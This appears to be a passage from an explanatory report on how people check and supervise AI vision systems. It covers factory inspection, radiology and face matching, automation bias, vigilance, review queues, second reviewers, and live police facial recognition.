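The arithmetic applies to any arrangement in which a person checks a yes-or-no answer. Write *e* for the share of cases that the model gets wrong, *w* for the share of its wrong answers that the person overrules and *r* for the share of its right answers that the person overrules. The person reduces the number of errors only if

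(1 − *e*)*r* < *ew*.

At Siemens the model was wrong about 1 board in 40 (*e* = 0.025). Even a worker who corrected all of its errors would have made the results worse overall if they had also overruled more than 1 in 39 of its right answers. A more accurate model leaves less room for mistaken corrections. If the model had been wrong about only 1 board in 200, the limit would have been 1 in 199.

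Senoner and colleagues argue that experienced workers overrule correct scores because they can't check an unexplained number against what they know. A worker who sees a score of 40, searches for a few seconds and finds nothing wrong might reasonably conclude that the model has made a mistake. The results fit this explanation, because the model had flagged at least four of the five faulty boards that the score-only group passed. The heatmap shows workers where to look. Both groups took about five seconds a board, so it didn't slow them down.

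The heatmap group did better than the model almost entirely because it rejected fewer good boards. On average it let through as many faulty boards as the model did. At the costs used earlier, €200 for an escape and €5 for a false reject, the model's errors on these 200 boards would cost €415 and the heatmap group's about €395. Having a person check all 200 at €0.50 each would cost €100 to save about €20, so the factory would lose money. It would do better to send people only the doubtful boards.

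The experiment covers one shift at one factory, and the comparison of wrong predictions uses the same five boards for everybody. Faults were also far more common than the workers were used to. Because nobody inspected the boards without the model, we can't tell whether the score alone made workers less accurate than they would have been unaided. The benefit of the heatmap seems fairly reliable, since untrained people recruited online gained 6.3 percentage points from it, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers.

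These measurements can replace the guesses in the earlier cost example. The score-only workers missed 18% of faults and wrongly rejected about 5% of good boards, which would put the upper threshold for human review at about 0.10. With the heatmap group's error rates, that threshold would rise to about 0.24, so it would be worth the factory sending more doubtful boards to people.

### Do heatmaps help elsewhere?

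Senoner and colleagues ran the same experiment with 113 radiologists in the United States, who each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lesion. The radiologists' balanced accuracy was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with a heatmap, compared with 82.2% for the model by itself.

The averages are similar to the factory's, but the heatmap did not help the radiologists catch the model's errors. They overruled 57.7% of its wrong predictions when they had only the score and 50.8% when they also had the heatmap. The improvement came from accepting more of its correct predictions, 82.1% with the heatmap compared with 72.4% without it.

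Both groups of radiologists found more of the lesions than the model did, 90.4% compared with 71.4%. They also wrongly reported lesions in more of the 43 clear X-rays, about 14 with the score alone and 10 with the heatmap, compared with 3 for the model. Senoner and colleagues attribute this to caution, since missing a lesion is worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. Balanced accuracy weights the two errors equally, so it understates the value of that caution.

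Knowing where to look probably helps circuit board inspectors more than radiologists. A missing component is obvious once a worker compares the right spot on the board with the same spot on the reference picture. A radiologist who knows which shadow the model reacted to still has to decide whether it is a lesion.

Heatmaps can also mark the wrong place. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2024) reports two experiments from TU Dresden that simulated inspection in a chocolate factory. Participants decided whether moulds contained faulty bars. They always knew how the AI had classified the mould, and in half of the experiment they also saw highlights on the areas that led to its classification. The highlights made people faster. They reduced errors when they marked the real fault, but increased errors when they marked an intact area and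 the fault was elsewhere. Eye tracking showed that, with highlights, people spent less time searching the rest of the mould and looked at the fault less often, although individuals differed a great deal.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled the results of 33 studies of AI explanations, of which heatmaps are one kind. Across 7,706 participants, people who saw an explanation did 0.09 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual results vary) better than people who saw only the AI's answer. The average person with an explanation would therefore outperform about 54% of those without one. The gain was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias, but 0.05 in those with the lowest, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

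By the same measure, the effect at Siemens was about 1 standard deviation and the effect among the radiologists was about half that. Haag found no type of explanation that worked reliably better than the others, and suggests that the benefit may depend on how well an explanation suits the task. If so, the Siemens result is believable but unusual, because the heatmap gave the workers exactly what they needed. A factory that wants the same benefit should test its own heatmaps, including on boards that the model gets wrong.

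### Comparing unfamiliar faces

An officer who receives a watchlist alert has to decide whether two pictures show the same stranger. People expect this to be easy, perhaps because they can easily recognise a friend in a poor photograph.

In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested how well 30 officers at the Sydney passport office could match people standing in front of them to photographs on a screen. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else and rejected 6% of the genuine ones. The test was fairly easy, because the photographs were only days old and each "impostor" picture came from a group of 17 students of the same sex, so the resemblance was often slight. A real fraudster can look for a passport whose owner resembles them.

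On a standard test with pairs of photographs, the officers got 79.2% right, compared with 81.3% for the general population. Length of service made no difference to accuracy in any of the tests, and nearly all the officers had taken a short course in comparing faces. White and colleagues suggest that officers don't improve because they rarely find out whether a decision was right. Some officers got everything right and others less than 70%, so the researchers recommend choosing staff by ability.

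Facial recognition can make the human check harder. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) used a system that compares each passport applicant with a database of more than a million photographs and displays the eight most similar. Student participants had to decide whether the applicant was among the eight and, if so, choose the right face. With adult faces, they were correct 45% of the time. The older photographs were taken about ten years before the new ones, and the software had selected the wrong faces because they were similar to the applicant's. False watchlist alerts arise in the same way, so the officer checking one is usually comparing two people who look alike.

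Passport staff who used the software in their daily work did no better than untrained people. Seven specialist examiners, who had more training and compared faces for much of the day, did 20 percentage points better. The group is small, and the effect of their training is hard to separate from that of selection.

### What the displayed answer does to the person's own

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) measured automation bias in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*. They asked 376 volunteers to rate a set of face pairs on a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain that the two were different people to absolutely certain that they were the same person. A control group saw only the faces. The other volunteers also saw a label saying "same person" or "different people", and each pair was labelled one way for half of them and the opposite way for the rest. The label shifted the ratings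 by a full step on the scale. The effect was the same whether the researchers attributed the label to a computer or to a human, even though the volunteers said they trusted computers more.

Howard and colleagues tested whether labels make people look less carefully at the faces. They used signal detection theory, which treats a person much like the software described earlier. The person forms an impression of how similar two faces are and answers "same" if it exceeds a personal threshold. The labels moved the volunteers' threshold but did not make them worse at telling matching pairs from different ones, as looking less carefully would have done. A reviewer can therefore study both photographs conscientiously and still lean towards the machine's answer.

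The algorithm's answer influences people more when the faces are hard to compare. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that it changed people's ratings more when the faces were masked. A wrong answer can also be worse than no answer. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* found that people were generally less accurate when a label was wrong than when the system left the pair unresolved. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, likewise found that participants who saw a wrong prediction did worse than those who had no AI. Telling participants that the algorithm was 95% or 70% accurate made no significant difference to how many pairs they judged correctly.

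People in the same experiments also make the opposite mistake of overruling the machine when it is right. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, had 129 people judge 78 difficult pairs, first alone and then after seeing a simulated algorithm's answer. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the algorithm was right 92.3% of the time. The participants' first answers were 65.3% correct and their final answers 78.9%. Copying the algorithm every time would have left 6 pairs wrong, but the average participant finished with about 16 wrong.

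In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) used an algorithm that was right about all 160 face pairs. They told participants that it had been more than 99.9% accurate on earlier pairs, but nobody got all the pairs right. Hua and colleagues cite luggage-screening experiments in which people with an automated aid also did worse than the aid alone.

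People seem more likely to follow the machine when they are unsure of their own answer. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, participants who had only guessed switched to the algorithm's answer in 33% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 6.7% for those who had said "definitely". But first answers marked "definitely" were correct only 73.9% of the time, so even the confident participants would on average have done better to defer to the algorithm.

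Some people do combine their own judgment with the machine's successfully. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, a relatively skilled group outperformed the algorithm with its help, although the average participant did not. In the study by Kokje and colleagues, between 30 and 40 of the 94 participants beat the AI, depending on what they had been told about its accuracy. Most of these experiments used members of the public, but a police force could select its reviewers by testing them with the system they will use.

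### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which is called the *low-prevalence effect*. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which participants missed about 25% of mismatched faces when half of the pairs were mismatches, and nearly 50% when only a tenth were. The personal threshold is again part of the explanation, because someone who has seen nine matching pairs in a row comes to expect a match and needs stronger evidence to report a mismatch.

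The size of the effect is unsettled. When Kokje and colleagues reduced the share of mismatches from 50% to 10% and then 5%, participants became more willing to answer "match", but their accuracy did not fall significantly. At the two lower rates, each participant saw only two or four mismatched pairs, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a fall. Papesh and Goldinger, unlike Kokje and colleagues, told participants after each answer whether it was right, which may have taught them more quickly that mismatches were rare.

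An inspector who looks at every board rarely sees a fault. If 1% of boards are faulty, faults are a tenth as common as the mismatches that people missed half the time, and staying alert is even harder over a long shift. The machine's mistakes may also be rare for an officer who sees only alerts. They were common in the watchlist example, where 10 of the 28 alerts were false, but if better software reduced false alerts to 1 in 20, the officer would gradually learn to expect a match. There would be fewer errors, but the officer might well catch a smaller share of them.

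In a test by Mueller and colleagues, 90% of the pairs matched, and participants who saw a plain "match" or "mismatch" from the algorithm had shifted towards answering "match" within the first 40 pairs. Participants who saw its similarity score shifted much less and accepted fewer impostors, because they could tell from a score just above the threshold that the match was uncertain. However, they were no better overall at distinguishing matches from mismatches. When Kokje and colleagues added a similarity rating to the algorithm's answer, accuracy rose by about one percentage point, and only on pairs where that answer was right. Displaying the score is easy and may reduce misses, but it is a weak safeguard against high-confidence errors.

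### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

People can adopt an algorithm's wrong answer even when it is hidden until they have made up their minds, which is an obvious remedy if seeing the answer first biases them. When Hua and colleagues hid the answer this way, participants still switched to it in 138 of the 774 judgments where the algorithm was wrong.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested two stricter versions. In the first, participants saw the AI's answer only if they asked for it, which they did for about a quarter of the face pairs. They tended to ask when unsure and then to accept it, and their overall accuracy did not change.

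In the second version, 86 participants gave their own answer first and were told only if the AI's answer differed. They could then keep or change their answer. Their final answers were correct 93.2% of the time, compared with 92.3% when they saw the AI's answer from the start, but this difference was not statistically significant. The AI alone was correct 92.5% of the time.

Although the delayed answer gave slightly better overall results, it made people worse at catching the AI's errors. Participants ended up agreeing with about 28% of the AI's wrong answers when they saw them immediately, and about 38% when they judged first. After judging first, they kept a correct judgment in 84% of the cases where the AI contradicted it. The problem was pairs where the person and the AI had independently made the same mistake, because no disagreement prompted a second look.

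The participants and the AI often got the same pairs wrong. The participants' first answers were wrong for 10.6% of the pairs that the AI got right and for 25.6% of the pairs that it got wrong. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on about 0.9% of all pairs, but the actual figure was 1.9%. Two people whom a neural network mistakes for each other evidently tend to look alike to humans too.

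Another remedy is to have a formula, rather than a person, combine the human and machine judgments. Kokje and colleagues cite work by Phillips and others in which a formula fused the separate judgments of one trained facial examiner and one algorithm, and the result was perfectly accurate on that test. The examiner never saw the algorithm's answer, so could not follow or overrule it. This seems the most promising use of an independent human judgment, though it requires skilled examiners and leaves open who is responsible for the result.

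Training may also help people catch the machine's errors. In *Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect*, Passalacqua, Pellerin and colleagues trained 102 people on a quality-control task with an AI that either made the decision or only assisted with it. Those who had made the decisions themselves learned more and coped better when the AI failed.

### Planted test images

Airport security systems insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and then show screeners whether they spotted the weapons. A factory could do the same with pictures of known faults, and a police force could do it with alerts it knows are false.

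The prevalence experiments suggest that planted targets should keep people more alert, but a factory would need to add many of them. If an inspector sees 1,000 boards a day and 10 are faulty, the factory would have to add 980 pictures of faulty boards to bring the share of faults up to one half, the level at which Papesh and Goldinger's participants missed only a quarter of their targets. This would nearly double the inspector's work. Adding a handful a day would hardly change what the inspector expects to see. Feedback on the planted pictures might help more, since White and colleagues report that training with feedback modestly improves face matching.

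Planted images are more clearly useful for measuring how often inspectors miss faults. If inspectors miss about 20% of faults, a factory needs about 250 planted faults to measure that rate to within five percentage points. One inspector could cover that many in a few months at three or four a day. To find out whether inspectors catch the machine's errors, the factory has to plant images of faulty boards that the model scored as good. If the model flags every planted fault, the test measures only how often inspectors agree with a correct warning.

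### A second reviewer

European law requires two people to confirm a match from some facial recognition systems, and factories sometimes inspect critical parts twice. If each inspector misses 20% of faulty boards and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 4% (0.20 × 0.20). That means 40 of every 1,000 faulty boards are missed, compared with 200 with one inspector.

Even if inspectors never confer, their errors are likely to be related, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose that four-fifths of the faults are easy to see, and each inspector misses 5% of those, while the rest are faint cracks, and each inspector misses 80% of them. Each inspector's average miss rate is still 20%. Of 1,000 faulty boards, both inspectors miss 2 of the 800 with easy faults and 128 of the 200 with faint cracks. Altogether, 130 faulty boards go undetected, more than three times as many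 as the simple calculation predicts.

| Faulty boards that escape, of 1,000 | One inspector | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors unrelated | 200 | 40 | 8 |
| One fault in five is hard to see | 200 | 130 | 103 |
| All inspectors miss the same boards | 200 | 200 | 200 |

In general, if *m* is the average miss rate and *v* is the variance of the miss rate from one fault to another, two inspectors who work separately will both miss a share *m*² + *v* of the faults. In the middle row, that share is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. Adding a third or fourth inspector can reduce *m* but does little to reduce *v*, which comes from differences between the faults.

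There is good evidence that people find the same faces difficult. Mueller and colleagues compared the ratings that three separate groups gave to the same pairs of faces without help from the algorithm. The average ratings of any two groups correlated at between 0.86 and 0.93, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They correlated with the algorithm's scores at only about 0.5 for matching pairs, and less for mismatched ones. Averaging over dozens of people hides individual differences, so two individual officers would agree less closely than the groups did. Still, a second person is likely to share more of the first person's errors than the algorithm does. Howard and colleagues cite an experiment in which pairs of people compared faces. These pairs did no better than their better member, or did worse than they would have if the two people's errors had been unrelated.

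How well a second reviewer catches errors also depends on what they see. Howard and colleagues found that a label influenced people just as much whether they believed it came from a human or a computer. An officer who receives a match marked "confirmed by a colleague" is therefore open to the same bias as one who receives it from the software. Two reviewers who both see the algorithm's answer are also subject to the same influence, even if neither sees the other's decision.

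The rule for combining two opinions determines which errors the second person can reduce. If either inspector can reject a board, fewer faulty boards escape but more good ones go to waste. If both officers must agree before a police stop, the second officer can prevent a wrongful stop but can also let a wanted person go. If two officers had the error rates from the Sydney passport desks and their errors were unrelated, both would accept about 2% of false matches, and at least one would reject about 12% of true ones. The 2% figure is surely too low for a pair of lookalikes chosen by software.

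A second check catches more of the faults that the first one misses if the two fail for different reasons. Suppose the factory replaces its second inspector with an electrical test that also misses 20% of faults, but its misses don't depend on how visible a fault is. Only 40 of the 1,000 faulty boards would then escape. The factory would need eight people looking at pictures to let fewer than 40 through.

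## Can one person supervise many cameras or production lines?

An inspector who checks every board can cover only one fast production line. A person on the loop can cover several, because the lines don't stop for them to approve each board.

A shift supervisor in charge of ten circuit-board lines might watch a few summary figures for each line, such as the share of boards rejected and the number waiting for review. They have to notice when a figure looks wrong, work out why, and, if necessary, stop the line or override the inspection system's decisions. If rejects on line 4 double, the cause may be a bad batch of components, which means the system is working correctly and should keep running. It may also be a dirty lens, which means the system is rejecting good boards. The reject figure is the same in both cases, so the supervisor has to look at some of the boards.

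CPNI's *Human factors in CCTV control rooms*, an official British guide, uses the term *situation awareness* for knowing what is going on well enough to decide what to do. It warns that operators who lose this awareness can quickly make wrong assumptions and decisions.

### When alerts outnumber the staff

A control room's workload depends on the number of cameras *N*, the alerts per camera per hour *a* and the average number of seconds *s* that an operator spends on each alert. The share of time that one operator is busy is

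*u* = *Nas*/3600.

In a hypothetical example, an operator who supervises 100 cameras, each raising one alert an hour, and spends 30 seconds on each alert is busy 83% of the time. A camera whose software analyses one image a second would raise that many alerts with a false-alert rate of just 1 in 3,600 images.

Alerts can be left waiting even when the operator seems to have time to spare, because they do not arrive evenly. In the standard queueing model, which assumes that alerts arrive at random and that some take much longer to check than others, an alert waits an average of *su*/(1 − *u*) seconds before the operator looks at it, where *s* is the average time in seconds to check an alert and *u* is the fraction of the operator's time spent checking alerts.

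| Cameras | Operator busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 30 seconds |
| 100 | 83% | 2.5 minutes |
| 110 | 92% | 5.5 minutes |
| 114 | 95% | 9.5 minutes |
| 120 or more | 100% | Keeps growing |

With 150 cameras, 30 more alerts arrive each hour than the operator can check. By the end of an eight-hour shift, 240 alerts are waiting, and a new one has to wait two hours. If two operators share the alerts from 200 cameras, each alert waits a little over a minute on average, compared with 2.5 minutes if each operator handles 100 cameras separately. The wait is shorter because one operator can take the next alert while the other deals with a slow one.

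The formula uses the mean checking time, which can be much longer than the median. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), experts took a median of 36 seconds to examine a woman's mammograms but a mean of 69. If checking times in a control room varied similarly, planning around the median would provide about half the staff needed.

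People under pressure may also spend less time on each case. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) followed 22 screeners at an international airport for four months as they inspected X-ray images of cabin baggage for up to an hour at a time. The share of planted threats they found held steady at low and average workloads. At high workloads, they sped up and found fewer threats the longer they worked.

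Meuter and Lacherez found a similar pattern in an earlier airport study, summarised by Buser and colleagues. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their detection rate fell from 94% to 87% over half an hour, but it did not fall when they worked more slowly. A manager who judges a control room by the length of its queue could therefore miss a drop in detection, since the queue may be short only because operators are checking less carefully.

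One faulty line can take up the time a reviewer needs for the others. Suppose one person reviews the doubtful boards from all ten lines. Each line makes 1,800 boards an hour and defers 1% of them, and each review takes ten seconds, so the reviewer is busy half the time. If a dirty lens raises deferrals on one line to 12%, the reviewer gets 63 minutes of work every hour, and boards from the nine healthy lines start to wait as well.

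### Bainbridge's ironies

Even a supervisor with a short queue may be poorly prepared to take over. The classic explanation comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge observed that designers often see operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but leave the operator the tasks nobody knows how to automate. The operator must monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails, and automation makes both harder.

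Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. Someone who once ran a plant by hand may, after years of watching it run itself, handle it like a beginner. They will probably have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal. They also need to know the current state of the process. According to Bainbridge, manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but a supervisor who must act at once has no time for that.

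Monitoring is difficult because the operator must check a computer that the company installed to make better or faster decisions than the operator could. The operator can't repeat the computer's work in real time, so can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge worried that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual work, which later generations would not have. The most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person, might therefore need the greatest investment in training. More than three decades later, a retrospective also titled *Ironies of Automation* (Strauch, 2017) concluded that the problems remained unresolved, despite many accident investigations and the research Bainbridge's paper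 had inspired.

Bainbridge's argument only partly fits vision systems. A supervisor of inspection lines does not have to control a chemical process by hand, and can judge a board independently by looking at it. But recognising a badly soldered joint is also a skill, and an inspector who now sees only charts gets little practice at it. Bainbridge drew on earlier studies and experience of industrial plants rather than a new experiment, so the paper gives good reasons to expect a loss of skill but does not measure how fast inspectors would lose it.

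### How long can people keep watching?

Bainbridge, citing Mackworth's experiments from the 1940s, wrote that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Mackworth had members of Britain's Royal Air Force watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Psychologists call the fall in performance over time a *vigilance decrement*. Studies of real or realistic inspection work have had more mixed results.

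*Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance* (Donald, Donald and Thatcher, 2015) provides the most direct evidence on surveillance cameras. In the study, 42 full-time operators and 31 novices watched a 90-minute video and reported four kinds of behaviour. They detected only half of the target behaviours and raised many false alarms. Detection declined over time among novices and among operators who did general surveillance at work, while special​ists held steady for the first hour and then improved. *Task disengagement and implications for vigilance performance in CCTV surveillance* (Donald and Donald, 2014), which had the same numbers of operators and novices, found that individuals managed their attention differently during the 90 minutes. Time limits may therefore matter less than choosing and training suitable people, although overall detection was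 low even with specialists included.

The number of screens also affects how many events people detect. *Looking for trouble*, a study of how operators search live video, cites an experiment by Tickner and Poulton in which people watched pictures from prison cameras. They detected 83% of suspicious events with 4 screens and 84% with 9, but only 64% with 16. The study also cites interviews in which half of the operators said they felt comfortable watching up to 4 screens at once.

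People can also miss an event on the one screen they are watching closely. Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014), in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, showed 171 people a staged fight and theft in an alley and asked them to describe anything suspicious aloud. During the incident, a woman at the back of the scene either left a parcel on the ground or walked through dressed as a pirate. Afterwards, 55% could not correctly report the woman with the parcel and 79% could not report the pirate. Even when any mention of a figure in the background counted as noticing her, 39% of all participants missed her.

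Infantry personnel with experience of monitoring cameras did no better than civilians in the study. Watching 42 minutes of footage first, instead of one minute, made no significant difference either. In a pilot test, Näsholm and colleagues told 20 people what to look for, and all 20 saw it. These results cast doubt on the idea that a person will catch whatever the software was not trained to find, because people also have trouble noticing unexpected events.

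Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no vigilance decrement when they analysed screening results for about 1.07 million women, whose mammograms 360 experts had examined. The experts found cancers just as often after 200 cases without a long break as they did at the start. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. They worked at their own pace and chose when to rest. The medical database Medline contained 608 studies on the vigilance decrement, but Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted only four earlier ones from real-world settings.

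The results probably conflict because targets stayed visible for different lengths of time. *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* (Speed, Silva and colleagues, 2015) points out that signals in classic vigilance experiments lasted 1.5 seconds at most, so a brief lapse of attention meant a miss. An airport screener can stop the belt and look again. Live video resembles the classic experiments, while a queue of saved clips is more like mammography. A control room would probably do better if software saved short clips for operators to review at their own pace than if operators watched a wall of screens. The advantage depends on having enough staff, since operators with a growing queue can't really choose their pace.

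### A drone that lowers its own autonomy

The division of work between person and machine can also change during operation. *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues, 2021) proposes this for DroneResponse, a system of several small drones that search for people in emergencies, such as someone who has fallen into a river. When a drone's vision model finds a likely victim, the drone normally starts tracking that person and notifies the operator. Under the proposal, it would instead wait for permission when the model seems unreliable.

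The procedure has five steps.

1. The vision model gives a possible victim a score.
2. The software estimates how uncertain the model is. It runs the model several times with different random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the answers vary. It also allows for known camera noise, such as glare and vibration, and filters out brief fluctuations.
3. The software compares the current weather, light and terrain with those in the training pictures. If few of those pictures showed snow, the training data covers a snowy river poorly.
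4. If the uncertainty is too high or the coverage too low, the software marks the model as unreliable.
5. The drone then acts on the score and the reliability mark together, according to the rules below.

| Score | Model reliable | Model unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| At or above the detection threshold | Tracks the person and notifies the operator | Sends an urgent alert and asks permission to track |
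| Between a lower alert threshold and the detection threshold | Sends a low-priority alert and continues its current task | The same |

In the paper's example, a drone flying over snow finds a possible victim with a score of 0.43. The detection threshold is 0.40, so the drone would normally start tracking, but because its training pictures included little snow, it prompts the operator to review the sighting. The operator can confirm the sighting, reject it so that the search continues, or request more images, in which case the drone moves to get a better view. On the ten-level scale, the decision to track drops from about level 7, where the machine acts and then informs the person, to level 5, where it needs approval.

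Unlike deferral based on the model's confidence score, the comparison in step 3 can bring in a person even when the model is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar scene.

Abraham and colleagues built prototypes of some of the parts. One labels the weather in a video, and another marks the river and people in footage from a fire department. They left choosing the thresholds and testing the complete system for future work, so the paper doesn't show that operators would make better decisions with it. They also recognise that a person who has been out of the loop may have to decide without enough awareness of the situation, as Bainbridge warned.

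Snow could also make every drone's model unreliable at once. If the operator couldn't handle all the alerts, Abraham and colleagues propose ranking them by priority and letting the drones still waiting use their "best judgments" until the operator had time. In a bad snowstorm, some drones would therefore regain autonomy when their vision models were least reliable. A camera network has the same weakness in heavy rain. If rain doubled the alerts from the 100 cameras in the earlier example, the backlog would grow by 80 alerts an hour.

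The method also requires enough time for a person to respond. Abraham and colleagues describe the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving test car in 2018, which had a human backup driver. The vision system detected a woman six seconds before the crash and classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. It recognised the need for emergency braking only 1.3 seconds before impact, and had no function to alert the driver. An alert at that point would almost certainly have come too late.

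### Checks that replace constant watching

A factory can replace much of the constant watching with checks, each for a particular kind of failure. The simplest is an automatic stop, which halts the belt if the camera sends no picture. An image alarm compares the brightness and sharpness of recent pictures with normal values. A *planted defect*, here a real board with a known fault, tests the camera, model and gate together. Another alarm sounds when the reject rate moves far from normal. In a random audit, an inspector examines some of the boards that the system passed.

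The table shows roughly how long each check would take to find each of three failures on a hypothetical circuit-board line that makes 1,800 boards an hour. As in the earlier example, 1% of boards are faulty, and the system normally catches 90% of those and wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones. Every hour, staff plant one easily detected faulty board and audit 20 passed boards, noticing 80% of the faults in the boards they audit. This assumes that nothing stops the belt and that boards pass if there is no picture.

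| Check | Camera sends no picture | Pictures too dark to show faults | New defect on 1% of boards, which the model always passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop | Seconds | Never | Never |
| Image alarm | Seconds | About a minute | Never |
| Planted defect | Up to 1 hour | Up to 1 hour | Never |
| Reject-rate alarm | 15 minutes | 2 hours | Never |
| Random audit | 6 hours on average | 6 hours on average | 6 hours on average |

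The audit is the slowest check for the first two failures and the only one that finds the third. About 1 in 100 passed boards has the new defect, so the auditor takes about six hours on average to find one (1/(20 × 0.01 × 0.8) = 6.25). By then, about 110 boards with the defect have left the line. Auditing 200 boards an hour would cut the delay to about 40 minutes, but at ten seconds a board it would take more than half of an inspector's time.

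The reject-rate alarm takes about two hours to detect the darkness because it has to distinguish a real change from chance. The line normally rejects about 68 boards in two hours. If the model stops finding faults but still wrongly rejects 1% of good boards, the count falls to about 36, a drop that would almost never happen by chance. A supervisor might welcome the drop as a sign of better production.

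Random audits work badly when the target is very rare. In the first police example, the camera missed 2 wanted people a day among nearly 100,000 passers-by who set off no alert. An officer who checked 1,000 of those faces a day would come across a missed person about once every 50 days. To recognise that person, the officer would have to compare every face with the whole watchlist. Police could learn more by putting volunteers on a test watchlist and having them walk past the camera, much like planting a faulty board on a production line.

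A factory that plants faulty boards as tests has to make sure that none of them reaches a customer. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, staff screened every bag again if the software had added an artificial threat to its image. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing the number of computer failures to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the system. A planted board avoids this problem because it tests the system without making it fail.

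Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, and argued that automatic systems should "fail obviously". A system that compensates for a fault can hide it until it is too late to correct. For example, software that brightens dark pictures could conceal a failing lamp until the pictures became useless. Stopping a belt loses the factory some production, but a security camera may have no equally safe state. Switching off its alerts prevents false alarms but leaves the area without automatic detection, so somebody has to know that the alerts are off and decide how to monitor the area.

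### Months on the loop

Oversight work can be dull, and people who find it pointless may do it badly. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors disliked the repetition, had little connection with the students or each other, and could not tell whether their corrections had any effect.

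The researchers made six changes to the interface. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review made the work more stimulating, and the tutors valued a feature for sharing cases with colleagues. They were still unsure whether their work mattered. Faas and colleagues consider this a problem with the oversight arrangement, which no interface can fix. The lecturer used the tutors' combined feedback to update the assistant only once during the study.

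Eight tutors reading text conversations provide only weak evidence about camera operators or inspectors. But their complaint about not seeing the effects of what they did probably also applies to an inspector who reports a faulty board that the model passed and never hears whether anyone adjusted the model. Telling inspectors what happened would take little effort and would give them the feedback that passport officers rarely get on their decisions.

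Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that overseeing AI agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and running code. Users receive so many approval requests that they stop reading them closely, and they lose skills because the agent does the work. Developers may then train the next system on these users' poor feedback.

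Some parts of this argument apply to vision systems better than others. The volume of material to understand is less of a problem, because a camera alert is usually one picture or a short clip, while an agent can produce long plans and records of its actions. Too many alerts can still make people less careful, as the airport results suggest. The training problem could arise in a factory that retrains its model on inspectors' decisions, because any model errors the inspectors accept would enter the training data.

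The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. Donald and colleagues tested people for only 90 minutes, and the airport screeners and mammography experts were still examining the images themselves. These studies therefore don't show what happens to inspectors who spend years supervising a system that examines the images for them. However, the quality-control experiment by Passalacqua and colleagues suggests that people learn more when they make the decisions.

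Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. An inspector can get similar practice without slowing the line by judging the 20 audited boards each hour before seeing the model's scores. This takes about three and a half minutes an hour and also checks for defects that the other alarms can't find.

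## How do police check a facial recognition match before acting on it?

Police use facial recognition in two main ways. In live recognition, cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. In retrospective search, software takes a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a shop's security camera, and looks for similar faces in a database of police photographs. In both cases a person is meant to check the match, but the material and time available for checking differ.

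| | Live recognition | Retrospective search |
|---|---|---|
| What the software compares | A passer-by with a watchlist | A crime image with a police database |
| Who checks first | An officer near the camera | A trained operator |
| What they look at | The camera image and a watchlist photograph | The crime image and a list of similar faces |
| How long they have | Until the person walks away | No fixed limit |
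| What may follow | An officer stops and talks to the person | An investigator looks for other evidence |

### Live recognition in London

As of March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used live facial recognition, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The High Court (2026) described the procedure of London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) in its ruling on the force's policy. If a passer-by's match score exceeds a set threshold, the software alerts specially trained officers in the street. They assess the images, decide whether the match is "viable" and choose what to do. A separate operator watches the video to make sure the system is working and to support those officers, but does not have to approve the match.

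The Met's minimum threshold is 0.6, but it has used 0.64 since July 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. The change removed alerts that scored between 0.6 and 0.64, which were probably wrong more often than the rest. It also means that officers get no alert for a wanted person who scores 0.62.

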